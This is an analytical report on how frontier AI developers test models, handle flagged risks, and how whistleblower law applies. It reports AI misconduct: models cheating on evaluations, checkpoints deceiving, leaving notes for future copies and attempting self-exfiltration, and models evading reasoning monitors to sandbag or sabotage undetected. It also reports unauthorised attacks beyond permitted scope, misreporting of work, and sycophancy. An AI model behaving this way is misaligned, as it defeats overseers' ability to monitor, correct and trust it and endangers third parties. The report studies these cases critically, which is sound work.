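OpenAI had publicly committed to testing versions of its models trained for a particular dangerous task. In 2025 Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, wrote in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that it was the only developer to have made this promise. He called the idea "truly laudable", but after reviewing the public reports he found it "not clear" that OpenAI was following through. The public evidence supports that doubt but doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise.

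That evidence is still awkward for OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary of the Financial Times report, OpenAI fine-tuned only older, less capable models for such tests. The o3-mini safety report included a result showing that GPT-4o could do a certain biology task after fine-tuning, but no comparable result for newer models. OpenAI replied, according to The Decoder, that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it follows best practices and documents them transparently. In that reply, OpenAI did not say whether it had fine-tuned the newer models for these tests.

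OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework in the same month. Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, reports that Adler was happy to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it had dropped its promise to test fine-tuned models. He mainly wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed off. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing on OpenAI's newest model release* quotes a post in which he accepted that people can "totally disagree" about whether such tests are needed, and thought it better to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it.

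Four months later, OpenAI published the study by Wallace and colleagues, which did use fine-tuning. The researchers wanted to know what an attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI was about to release with open weights. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and trained the model not to refuse and to do as well as possible in biology and hacking.

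The effect of fine-tuning varied widely. In a biology test with long written answers, the released model scored 0.0 because it refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline. In a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned version still fell short of the experts. Overall, it did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model the company had rated below its "High" danger level. The researchers did not fine-tune rival open-weight models in the same way, and they say they therefore underestimated those models. This would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which would work against OpenAI's interest in releasing it.

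METR reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, limited to what OpenAI could do within 14 business days. One was to separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the urgent ones. The main gap was the criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI said it had fixed its thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't show them to METR.

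The study shows that OpenAI was able and willing to run such tests on an open-weight model in 2025, but not that it had run them on the closed models Adler was asking about. OpenAI had a particular reason to be careful with gpt-oss, since a developer can do very little about an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

### Faulty grading and cheating

Grading can lower a score if the answer key is wrong, the marking software rejects a correct answer in an unexpected format, or a broken task is impossible to solve. If 15% of the tasks are broken, even a perfect model can score only 85%. But grading errors can just as easily raise a score. METR's review led OpenAI to check its test of laboratory protocols, and an earlier version turned out to have overestimated the models. OpenAI fixed the test and reran all the models.

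A model that cheats poses a harder problem. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. METR (2026) detected more of it in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. The tests measured the model's time horizon, the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR published three estimates in June 2026:

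| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where the test is reliable |

None of these rules is obviously right. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, and scoring it as a success overstates that ability if it couldn't. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide.

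METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the general trend in AI, to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art. METR's standard method gives the lowest of the three figures. If METR had published only that figure, it would have followed its own rules but left readers too confident in a low estimate. It published all three with its reasons, which let readers see how much the result depended on the grading. A developer with a similar problem could do the same with almost no extra work.

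### Less time and thinner access

The Financial Times report of April 2025 was mainly about how little time testers had to evaluate OpenAI's models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a news summary from Investing.com, says that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days, and that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. The Decoder adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3.

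OpenAI disputed the impression. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to the efficiency of automated tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's safety practices were still "really rigorous" and suggested that talk of reduced testing was not "very fair". Automation can reasonably explain part of the change, since software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but it explains less about work that needs people, such as building a new scaffold or finding out why a model failed.

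TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models* quotes METR as saying that it tested o3 in "a relatively short time" with simple scaffolds, and expected higher performance with more elicitation effort. This public statement from an outside tester is good evidence that the published result understated o3's capability, but it is no evidence that OpenAI wanted a low result.

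Testers were still short of time in 2026. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week, compared with the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. They argue that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. Its three experts spent a total of about 22 hours talking to the model, and SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get past the safeguards.

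In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to test a model. Testers also often had to share a single connection to the model with other groups, and hit its usage limit before they could finish. These limits could cause them to miss capabilities. Giving a model 29 attempts at each of 50 tasks takes 1,450 runs. If the limit allowed 200 runs a day, this would take more than a week, so a tester with seven days would have to cut attempts, tasks or both.

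Limited access, like limited time, can make a test understate what a model can do. Charnock and colleagues note that outside testers often see only a model's answers, sometimes with its reasoning. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, a tester who collects 100 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A tester with deeper access may be able to read the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, and could use them to estimate the chance of a short answer directly. Fine-tuning the model or inspecting its internal workings can reveal other abilities that prompts don't bring out.

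Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) asks for at least the model's full reasoning, the ability to fine-tune it, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools and some of the model's internal states. One reason is that recent models can sometimes tell when they are being tested and behave differently, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. Apollo Research also proposes giving outside testers access equivalent to what the developer's own testers have, unless the developer can show that the outside testers don't need it.

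The organisations making these arguments test models themselves and would benefit from better access, so we shouldn't rely on their word alone. The case would be stronger if someone gave one team a week with a model and an equally good team a month, then compared their findings. But the effect of refusals has been large enough to measure, and Wallace and colleagues work for a developer. In their biology test, a tester with only the released version of gpt-oss would have reported a score of zero.

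### What developers can say in their defence

Thorough testing is expensive. Wallace and colleagues assumed a computing budget in the millions of dollars for one attacker and one model. Good test material can be expensive too. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test based on unpublished software flaws. Information about a single flaw can sell for $50,000 to $100,000, and he would have to bid against governments for it.

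Deeper access also creates risks. A model without refusals could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The probabilities that testers use to find rare answers can also help a competitor work out the model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with secure connections, on-site work and limited accounts. These measures take staff time, though, and some companies may have nobody experienced enough to set them up.

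Developers also face real deadlines. A developer that waits a month for an outside test may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, and it may have improved the model before the test ends. A developer that gives testers one week because its launch is in eight days has an ordinary commercial motive, even if we think safety should come first, and it need not care what the score is.

Perhaps the developer's best defence is that nobody has defined how much elicitation is enough. There is always another prompt to try or tool to add, so every test understates what the model can do to some extent. A tester who accuses a developer of misconduct therefore needs to show more than that a higher score was possible.

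### Telling misconduct from a limited test

It helps to ask whether the developer knew the test's design would lower the score, whether it had the resources to fix the problem, and whether it told readers about the limitation.

The developer's knowledge is easier to prove for some design choices than for others. Few people would predict which way a bug in the marking software will push the scores. But OpenAI's own researchers wrote in 2025 that testing only the released version of an open-weight model has a "key flaw", because attackers can fine-tune it, so OpenAI could hardly claim now that it didn't know. In a reply to Adler's post, someone who said his team had helped start this field in 2022 recalled everyone agreeing at the time that the tests would eventually have to include fine-tuning. This is one person's memory, but it suggests that experts understood the direction of the error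 early on.

Remedies vary widely in cost. A month's delay may be very expensive. Ten attempts cost about ten times as much as one, which may be trivial for short questions and prohibitive for tasks that run for days. Counting the refusals in a finished test costs almost nothing. Apollo Research's idea of equal access is useful here. If the developer's own team already uses a version without refusals, the developer can't easily say that making one would have been too expensive. It could still have security reasons for not sharing that version with outsiders, but those don't explain leaving it out of its own tests.

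Testers can report an understated result honestly by disclosing that it is probably too low. METR did this for o3 when it said that it expected higher performance with more effort, so readers knew to treat the score as a lower bound. The warning in the o3-mini system card is weaker because it says only that performance may vary, not whether the released model is more likely to be better or worse.

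Suppose a developer learns from a trial run that its model refuses 40% of the tasks, and it has a version that doesn't refuse and enough time to test it. Testing the refusing version anyway and reporting its 36% score as the measure of what the model can do would look like misconduct. If the developer published the refusal rate next to the score, readers could work out that the model succeeded on 60% of the tasks it attempted, and the test would be poor but not deceptive.

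The real cases are less clear. OpenAI must have known that a few days of testing would find less than a few months, but fixing that would have meant delaying a launch, and METR was free to tell the public that it had been short of time. OpenAI understood the fine-tuning problem well enough to make a public promise about it, and four months after dropping that promise it was able to run such tests for gpt-oss. It is still disputed whether OpenAI was open about what it had tested and what it had stopped promising to test. Adler's complaint is reasonable on that point, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI designed a test to produce a low score.

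An outside tester is most likely to get good evidence by asking in writing, before the test starts, for the version, tools or extra days that would close the expected gap. The request can describe that gap using the refusal rate or the success rate from a trial run. If the developer says no, its reasons are on record. If it then publishes the low score without mentioning the limit, it can't say that nobody pointed out the problem.

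## When is it wrong to release a model whose tests flagged substantial risk?

A developer might report an alarming result from a well-built test in full and then release the model. The release alone doesn't show that the developer ignored the warning, even if an outside tester feels that it did, because developers expect their best models to reach danger thresholds and have procedures for releasing them afterwards.

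### From flag to release

The process starts when a developer finds that a model has reached a threshold, or that it can't rule this out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports the weaker finding. Anthropic had not established that the model could give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it couldn't rule this out, so it released the model under stricter safeguards called ASL-3. It gave its decision-makers all the scores from the many checkpoints it tested during training, including any that indicated more risk than the final model's, rather than only the lowest.

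The developer then adds safeguards. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not release a model at its High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model at Critical, the next level up, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

Next, the developer has to judge the remaining risk, which is the hardest step for an outsider to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Companies tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Two people can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

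Outside testers supply some of the evidence, but they don't make the final decision. For Opus 4, one Anthropic team wrote a report on the model's capabilities and a second team wrote a critique of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the safety framework, received both documents and made the final decision on the safeguards. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations.

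Before release, the developer may have fixed the flagged problem, reduced the risk and disclosed what was left, accepted the risk openly, or ignored or hidden it. Ignoring or hiding a serious risk is the clearest case of misconduct. A developer can handle several flags in one release differently, so a tester has to look at each flag separately.

### Advice against releasing Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early checkpoint of Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo Research found that the checkpoint engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests the checkpoint fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself, or tried to write self-propagating worms. Apollo Research didn't think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but it found the rate of deception so high that it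 advised against deploying the model "either internally or externally".

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, and the release is easier to defend because Apollo Research had tested an earlier version. That early checkpoint was far too willing to obey harmful system prompts, the instructions that set up a model's role before a user writes anything. Most of Apollo Research's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic later changed the training several times, partly by restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out, and believed it had largely solved the problem. It thought this obedience explained most, but not all, of Apollo Research's findings.

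The weak point is that Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final model. It relied on its own similar scenarios, which suggested that Opus 4 now behaved roughly like other models on the market. A comment quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* calls it "a strange choice" not to hire Apollo Research again for the final tests. The same commenter thought companies that neither admit such risks nor try to reduce them were far worse.

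In this case, we have only the developer's word that the risk was fixed. Anthropic published Apollo Research's advice and admitted that nobody had rerun the tests, so it is hard to accuse the company of hiding anything. Apollo Research could also have tried at least some of its scenarios on the public model once it was on sale.

Anthropic accepted a different risk in the same release. If Opus 4 believed it had already begun copying itself off Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic trained against this only very late, and the behaviour was "still largely present in the final model". The company released the model anyway because it judged that its security would stop such an attempt and that its models rarely start one. A tester might doubt that judgement, but would need to know a lot about Anthropic's security to refute it.

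### GPT-6 Astra: reduced, disclosed and still disputed

The release of GPT-6 Astra followed the procedure more visibly than most. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet its new security controls. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by 1 September the company had concluded that the model was at Critical. In tests with experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI released the model two days later, at first limiting access to its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

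One of the safeguards was better training to refuse. In tests where attackers try to trick the model into helping, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets past Astra's refusals is

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

For GPT-5.6 Sol it would be over 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model that agrees to help may still fail at the task, but the calculation shows why refusals are not enough against a patient attacker. OpenAI also used automatic filters, stricter treatment of risky accounts, and monitors that can stop the model while it is working. An outside tester who measured only the refusals would know little about the remaining risk, even though the figure was correct.

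On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed a weakness in the monitoring. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI openly accepted this part of the risk by disclosing the weakness and releasing the model anyway.

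AISI, the British government's testing institute, had also tested Astra before its release, with less reassuring results. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an attack reaches its target through software the target depends on. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and went ahead anyway.

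OpenAI's own test gave the opposite result. OpenAI set the models extremely hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Both results can be right, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to exceed their limits. AISI also counted completed attacks, so some of the increase may come from Astra's greater skill. Still, OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", and anyone who had seen only OpenAI's test would have been too confident about how well the model stays within its limits.

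AISI's result doesn't show that the release was wrong, since OpenAI's standard safeguards were off in those tests and AISI noted that the model may have realised it was in a simulation. But it is a flag from a competent outside tester, and people can weigh it because it is public. OpenAI may still have disclosed less about the remaining risk than it had promised. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleges that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so.

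### When testers are uneasy but the numbers look good

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and that people sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

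Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI considered holding it back because of the testers' impressions but decided to launch, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on a Friday and began to reverse it the following Monday.

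OpenAI's decision to release the model looks more like bad judgement than misconduct. The testers' warning was vague, and nobody had named sycophancy as the problem, though OpenAI staff had discussed that risk for some time. The release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI considered the testers' unease but wrongly gave more weight to the numbers, including user ratings. But users learned of that unease only after the rollback, so they had no chance to be careful. If the testers had written down what felt wrong, with examples, OpenAI would have found their warning harder to override.

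Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics look good. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of such problems. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission. It had also become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the danger of unauthorised actions.

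We can't tell from outside where that bar was, or whether commercial or political pressure played a part in a month when OpenAI was already under scrutiny. But the case shows that a flagged risk can stop a release at OpenAI, which makes it harder to claim that the company's tests are only for show.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The closest public case to an ignored flag is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this was its first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's list of safeguards, including safety training, automated monitoring, and restricted access to the advanced capabilities.

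OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards for a model with high cyber risk, to prevent it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project alleged that these safeguards were missing, because it found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release. If they were missing, OpenAI had broken its own framework, which SB 53 had required it to follow since January.

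OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified in the system card that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led the rankings for autonomous work, and that any clarification should have come before the release.

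In its reply, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy and was relying on proxies. It was therefore uncertain about both parts of its own condition, but it assumed the worst about the model's cyber abilities while accepting an imperfect negative result on autonomy. This might be justified if, for instance, the proxy tests left a wide margin. But as the previous section showed, when a model fails a test, that is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

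Even so, OpenAI openly set out its reading of the framework in the system card. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, The Midas Project describes the case under the heading "Evading the rules" and sees a pattern of companies setting aside commitments that conflict with a release. The GPT-5.3-Codex evidence alone cannot support that broader claim, but it does show that OpenAI resolved an unclear rule in its own favour when the rule would otherwise have put it at a disadvantage.

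In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has since subpoenaed OpenAI over other events, including the attack on Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In November the state sued. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices over the Hugging Face attack. These allegations are not an official finding that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke SB 53.

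The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, so a developer can mishandle a flagged risk long before any release. In July, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally looked "awfully like" it had met the Critical criteria. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. If Calvin was right, OpenAI should already have had its Critical safeguards in place during the model's development.

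### Changing the promise

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on a few words in one framework, and most frameworks are worded more loosely. When Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks, Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can release almost anything without breaking that promise. The scores measure what companies put in writing, so a careless developer with a detailed policy could outscore a careful one with a vague policy.

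Companies can also change their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. Anthropic's February 2026 policy dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Suppose a developer has such a pledge, its new model crosses a threshold, and adequate safeguards won't be ready for three months. Releasing the model now would break the pledge. If the developer removes the pledge first, the same release complies with the framework, although it is just as dangerous.

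A developer may have an honest reason to change its framework, such as an early rule that turns out to be pointless or impossible to follow. The timing helps to show whether a change is honest, because a developer that changes a rule after seeing the result it applies to has a conflict of interest. Choosing a metric after seeing the scores creates much the same conflict. A tester should therefore keep a dated copy of the framework in force when they raised the flag and compare it with the one in force on the day of the release.

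A breach of the framework is good evidence that a developer broke a promise, and under SB 53 it can lead to a fine. It is weaker evidence of danger, because the missing safeguard might not have mattered much. Compliance is also poor evidence of safety. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's minimum requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

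### Reporting a risk that the developer accepted openly

Suppose a developer finds a grave risk, reduces it as far as it can, describes the remaining risk in the system card and releases the model. It has not lied or broken a promise. An outside tester could still argue that an authority should hear about the risk, because the people who would bear it never agreed to it. The victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model, and a system card gives them no way to refuse. Hugging Face, for example, did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) similarly argues that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost" of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

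The argument is stronger when the possible harm is very large. If a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to an attack that kills 10,000 people, the expected toll is ten deaths. The release might save more lives than that by helping people defend their computer systems or find new medicines. But the developer profits from the release, so it is a poor choice as the only judge of whether the benefits outweigh the risk.

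OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have defended broad release by comparing AI with cars. According to the Los Angeles Times, they argued that society made driving safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, without stopping people from driving. The comparison is reasonable, but it partly supports the tester. Public authorities, not carmakers, wrote the traffic laws, and they could write good ones only because someone told them how people were getting hurt.

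The best reply is that an outside tester sees only part of the evidence. Apollo Research's advice concerned a checkpoint that Anthropic changed before release, and AISI ran its attack simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Anthropic also had evidence about Opus 4 that Apollo Research did not produce, such as reviews of the model's behaviour during training and in pilot use. A tester who finds something dangerous and concludes that the release is dangerous may be badly wrong. False alarms can also do harm, because a developer that expects every rejected warning to reach a regulator may invite fewer testers or show them less.

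I think this reply defeats a public accusation that the release was wrong, but not a more limited report.

A tester can tell an authority what they found, in which version and with which safeguards on, and leave it to the authority to ask what the developer did next. If the system card already contains these details, the report adds little. The report is much more useful if the tester knows that the developer played down the finding in the card, or claimed to have fixed the problem and refused to let anyone rerun the test.

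## Which kinds of reportable wrongdoing does American law recognise here?

A whistleblower law protects reports only on certain subjects, which make up its material scope. A tester who has noticed one of the four kinds of conduct therefore has to match it to a subject that some law covers. Whether that law also protects someone who doesn't work for the developer is a separate question.

Some of these laws cover only broken rules, while others also cover dangers. A developer can release a very dangerous model without breaking any rule, and some violations, such as leaving a required item out of a report, may not endanger anyone.

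### Broken laws and misleading statements

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, applies to every industry. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that it forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for reporting what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. It doesn't cover reports of dangers that are legal. But when a legislature makes new conduct illegal, section 1102.5 automatically covers reports of that conduct.

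The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) made several things illegal that a tester might notice. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on large ones, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That count is probably out of date, but a tester may still not know how much computing went into a particular model.

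Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its own safety framework. The ban could cover a system card, a letter to a regulator or an interview, because it isn't limited to particular documents.

The ban exempts a developer's statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely calls a model safe without asking the testing team what it found may have acted in good faith, but the statement was hardly reasonable.

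The word "misleading" matters because selective reporting rarely involves a false statement. In the earlier five-run example, the developer accurately reported one low score, but leaving out the other four scores could still make the report misleading.

If the developer says nothing about a test, there may be no statement to call misleading, but a large developer also has a duty to disclose. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. The summaries don't have to include every run, but a card that left out the outside testers altogether could break this rule even if every sentence in it were true.

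SB 53 lets developers redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer can therefore lawfully omit trade secrets, but only if it discloses the omission.

### Breaking one's own framework

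A large developer must also comply with the framework it has published. Failing to do so is a violation even if nobody is harmed, so the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex without showing that the model had hurt anyone.

SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards before a release, and how it uses outside testers. But it lets the developer choose the approach, so a broken promise is easier to prove if the developer committed to something precise than if it promised to test "as appropriate".

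A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore lawfully drop a pledge to pause, release a model and explain the change weeks later.

The maximum penalty for breaking the framework or making a misleading statement is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that misled the public about catastrophic risk would break the law without facing that fine.

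### Dangers that may be legal

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about advanced AI. One of their complaints was that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

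SB 53 protects certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, even if the developer has broken no law. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk that the developer's work creates.

However, the statute covers only dangers in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human supervision. The supply-chain attack from AISI's simulations would qualify if GPT-6 Astra carried it out on its own in the real world and the damage could be large enough, but LawAI points out that it would not qualify at any scale if a criminal directed the model.

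The definition also excludes information available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A tester who reports a biological danger therefore needs evidence that the model adds something to what textbooks and search engines already provide. An uplift study measures this directly, unlike a virology quiz.

The size of the harm required is more controversial. A single incident must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. LawAI calls the 50-death threshold unprecedented and compares it with New York's whistleblower protections, which cover significant harm to even one person. LawAI worries that potential whistleblowers will keep quiet because they can't calculate how many people a new kind of technology might kill.

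LawAI's objection that a risk of 49 deaths would not count is a little too strong, since the statute counts serious injuries as well as deaths. But the threshold does ignore how likely the harm is. Compare two invented risks:

- a 90% chance of an accident that kills 45 people and injures nobody else, with an expected toll of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 deaths;
- a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills 10,000, with an expected toll of 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 deaths.

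The accident is about four times worse on average, but it could count as a catastrophic risk only if it also caused over $1 billion in damage. The attack could count without that much damage, but it might not, because the risk must be "foreseeable and material" and the statute sets no probability threshold for that standard.

A defender of the threshold could answer that the law is meant for disasters and that other laws cover smaller harms. The exact number will rarely decide a case about weapons, because a model that can help someone kill 49 people can probably help them kill 51. The number is more likely to matter for a model that commits crimes against a few people at a time.

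The single-incident rule has a similar effect. If a model helps 20 unconnected poisoners kill ten people each, 200 people die, but no single incident comes near 50 deaths. A tester who reports before anyone has been hurt can often avoid this problem by describing one plausible attack that is large enough. That won't work if the harm is inherently spread across many separate incidents. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o encouraged impulsive actions among many separate users, so its harms would not have met the single-incident rule, and it wasn't dangerous in any of the listed ways.

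### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792, 2025), which Congress has not passed, would protect reports of an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability".

An AI violation can be a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI. It can also be "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second definition has no minimum number of deaths and no list of dangers, so a risk to 45 people could count, as could a cyberattack directed by a criminal.

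A breach of state law is not in itself an AI violation, though, so a researcher who reported that a developer had broken its SB 53 framework would have no federal protection on that ground alone. Gitau and colleagues object that California, New York, Colorado and Illinois are legislating on AI faster than Congress. They would add state AI laws to the definition, and they point out that the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, already includes violations of "any law".

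Gitau and colleagues also object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". The Whistleblower Protection Act protects disclosures of a substantial and specific danger, a phrase that courts have interpreted for three decades. The AI bill also requires a failure to respond appropriately, which they believe no federal whistleblower law has done before. They argue that this doubles the burden, since the whistleblower must show both that the danger exists and that the developer's response was inadequate. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so an employer could point to almost any measure, however cosmetic, and claim that the report was never protected.

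"Double" is somewhat overstated, because the bill also protects a person who "reasonably believes" that the conduct is an AI violation. The whistleblower would need grounds for believing two things but would not have to prove both. Still, the extra requirement is especially hard for an outside tester to meet, because testers usually can't see what the developer did about the danger.

The phrase has some merit because a company that has handled a danger properly has done nothing wrong. That is a reason not to punish the company for the danger, but not a good reason to let it punish the person who reported it. If Congress removed the phrase, a developer that had responded well could show its response to the authority.

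The bill defines an AI security vulnerability as a security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology "by theft or other means". This would include a tester's login that also opened the folder holding the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). None of the four observations fits the definition, because they concern what a developer tells people about a model and how the developer decides to release it.

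### Investors, government buyers and customers

Older laws against fraud and deception also apply to AI companies. Section 1102.5 covers violations of law, so it covers breaches of these laws too.

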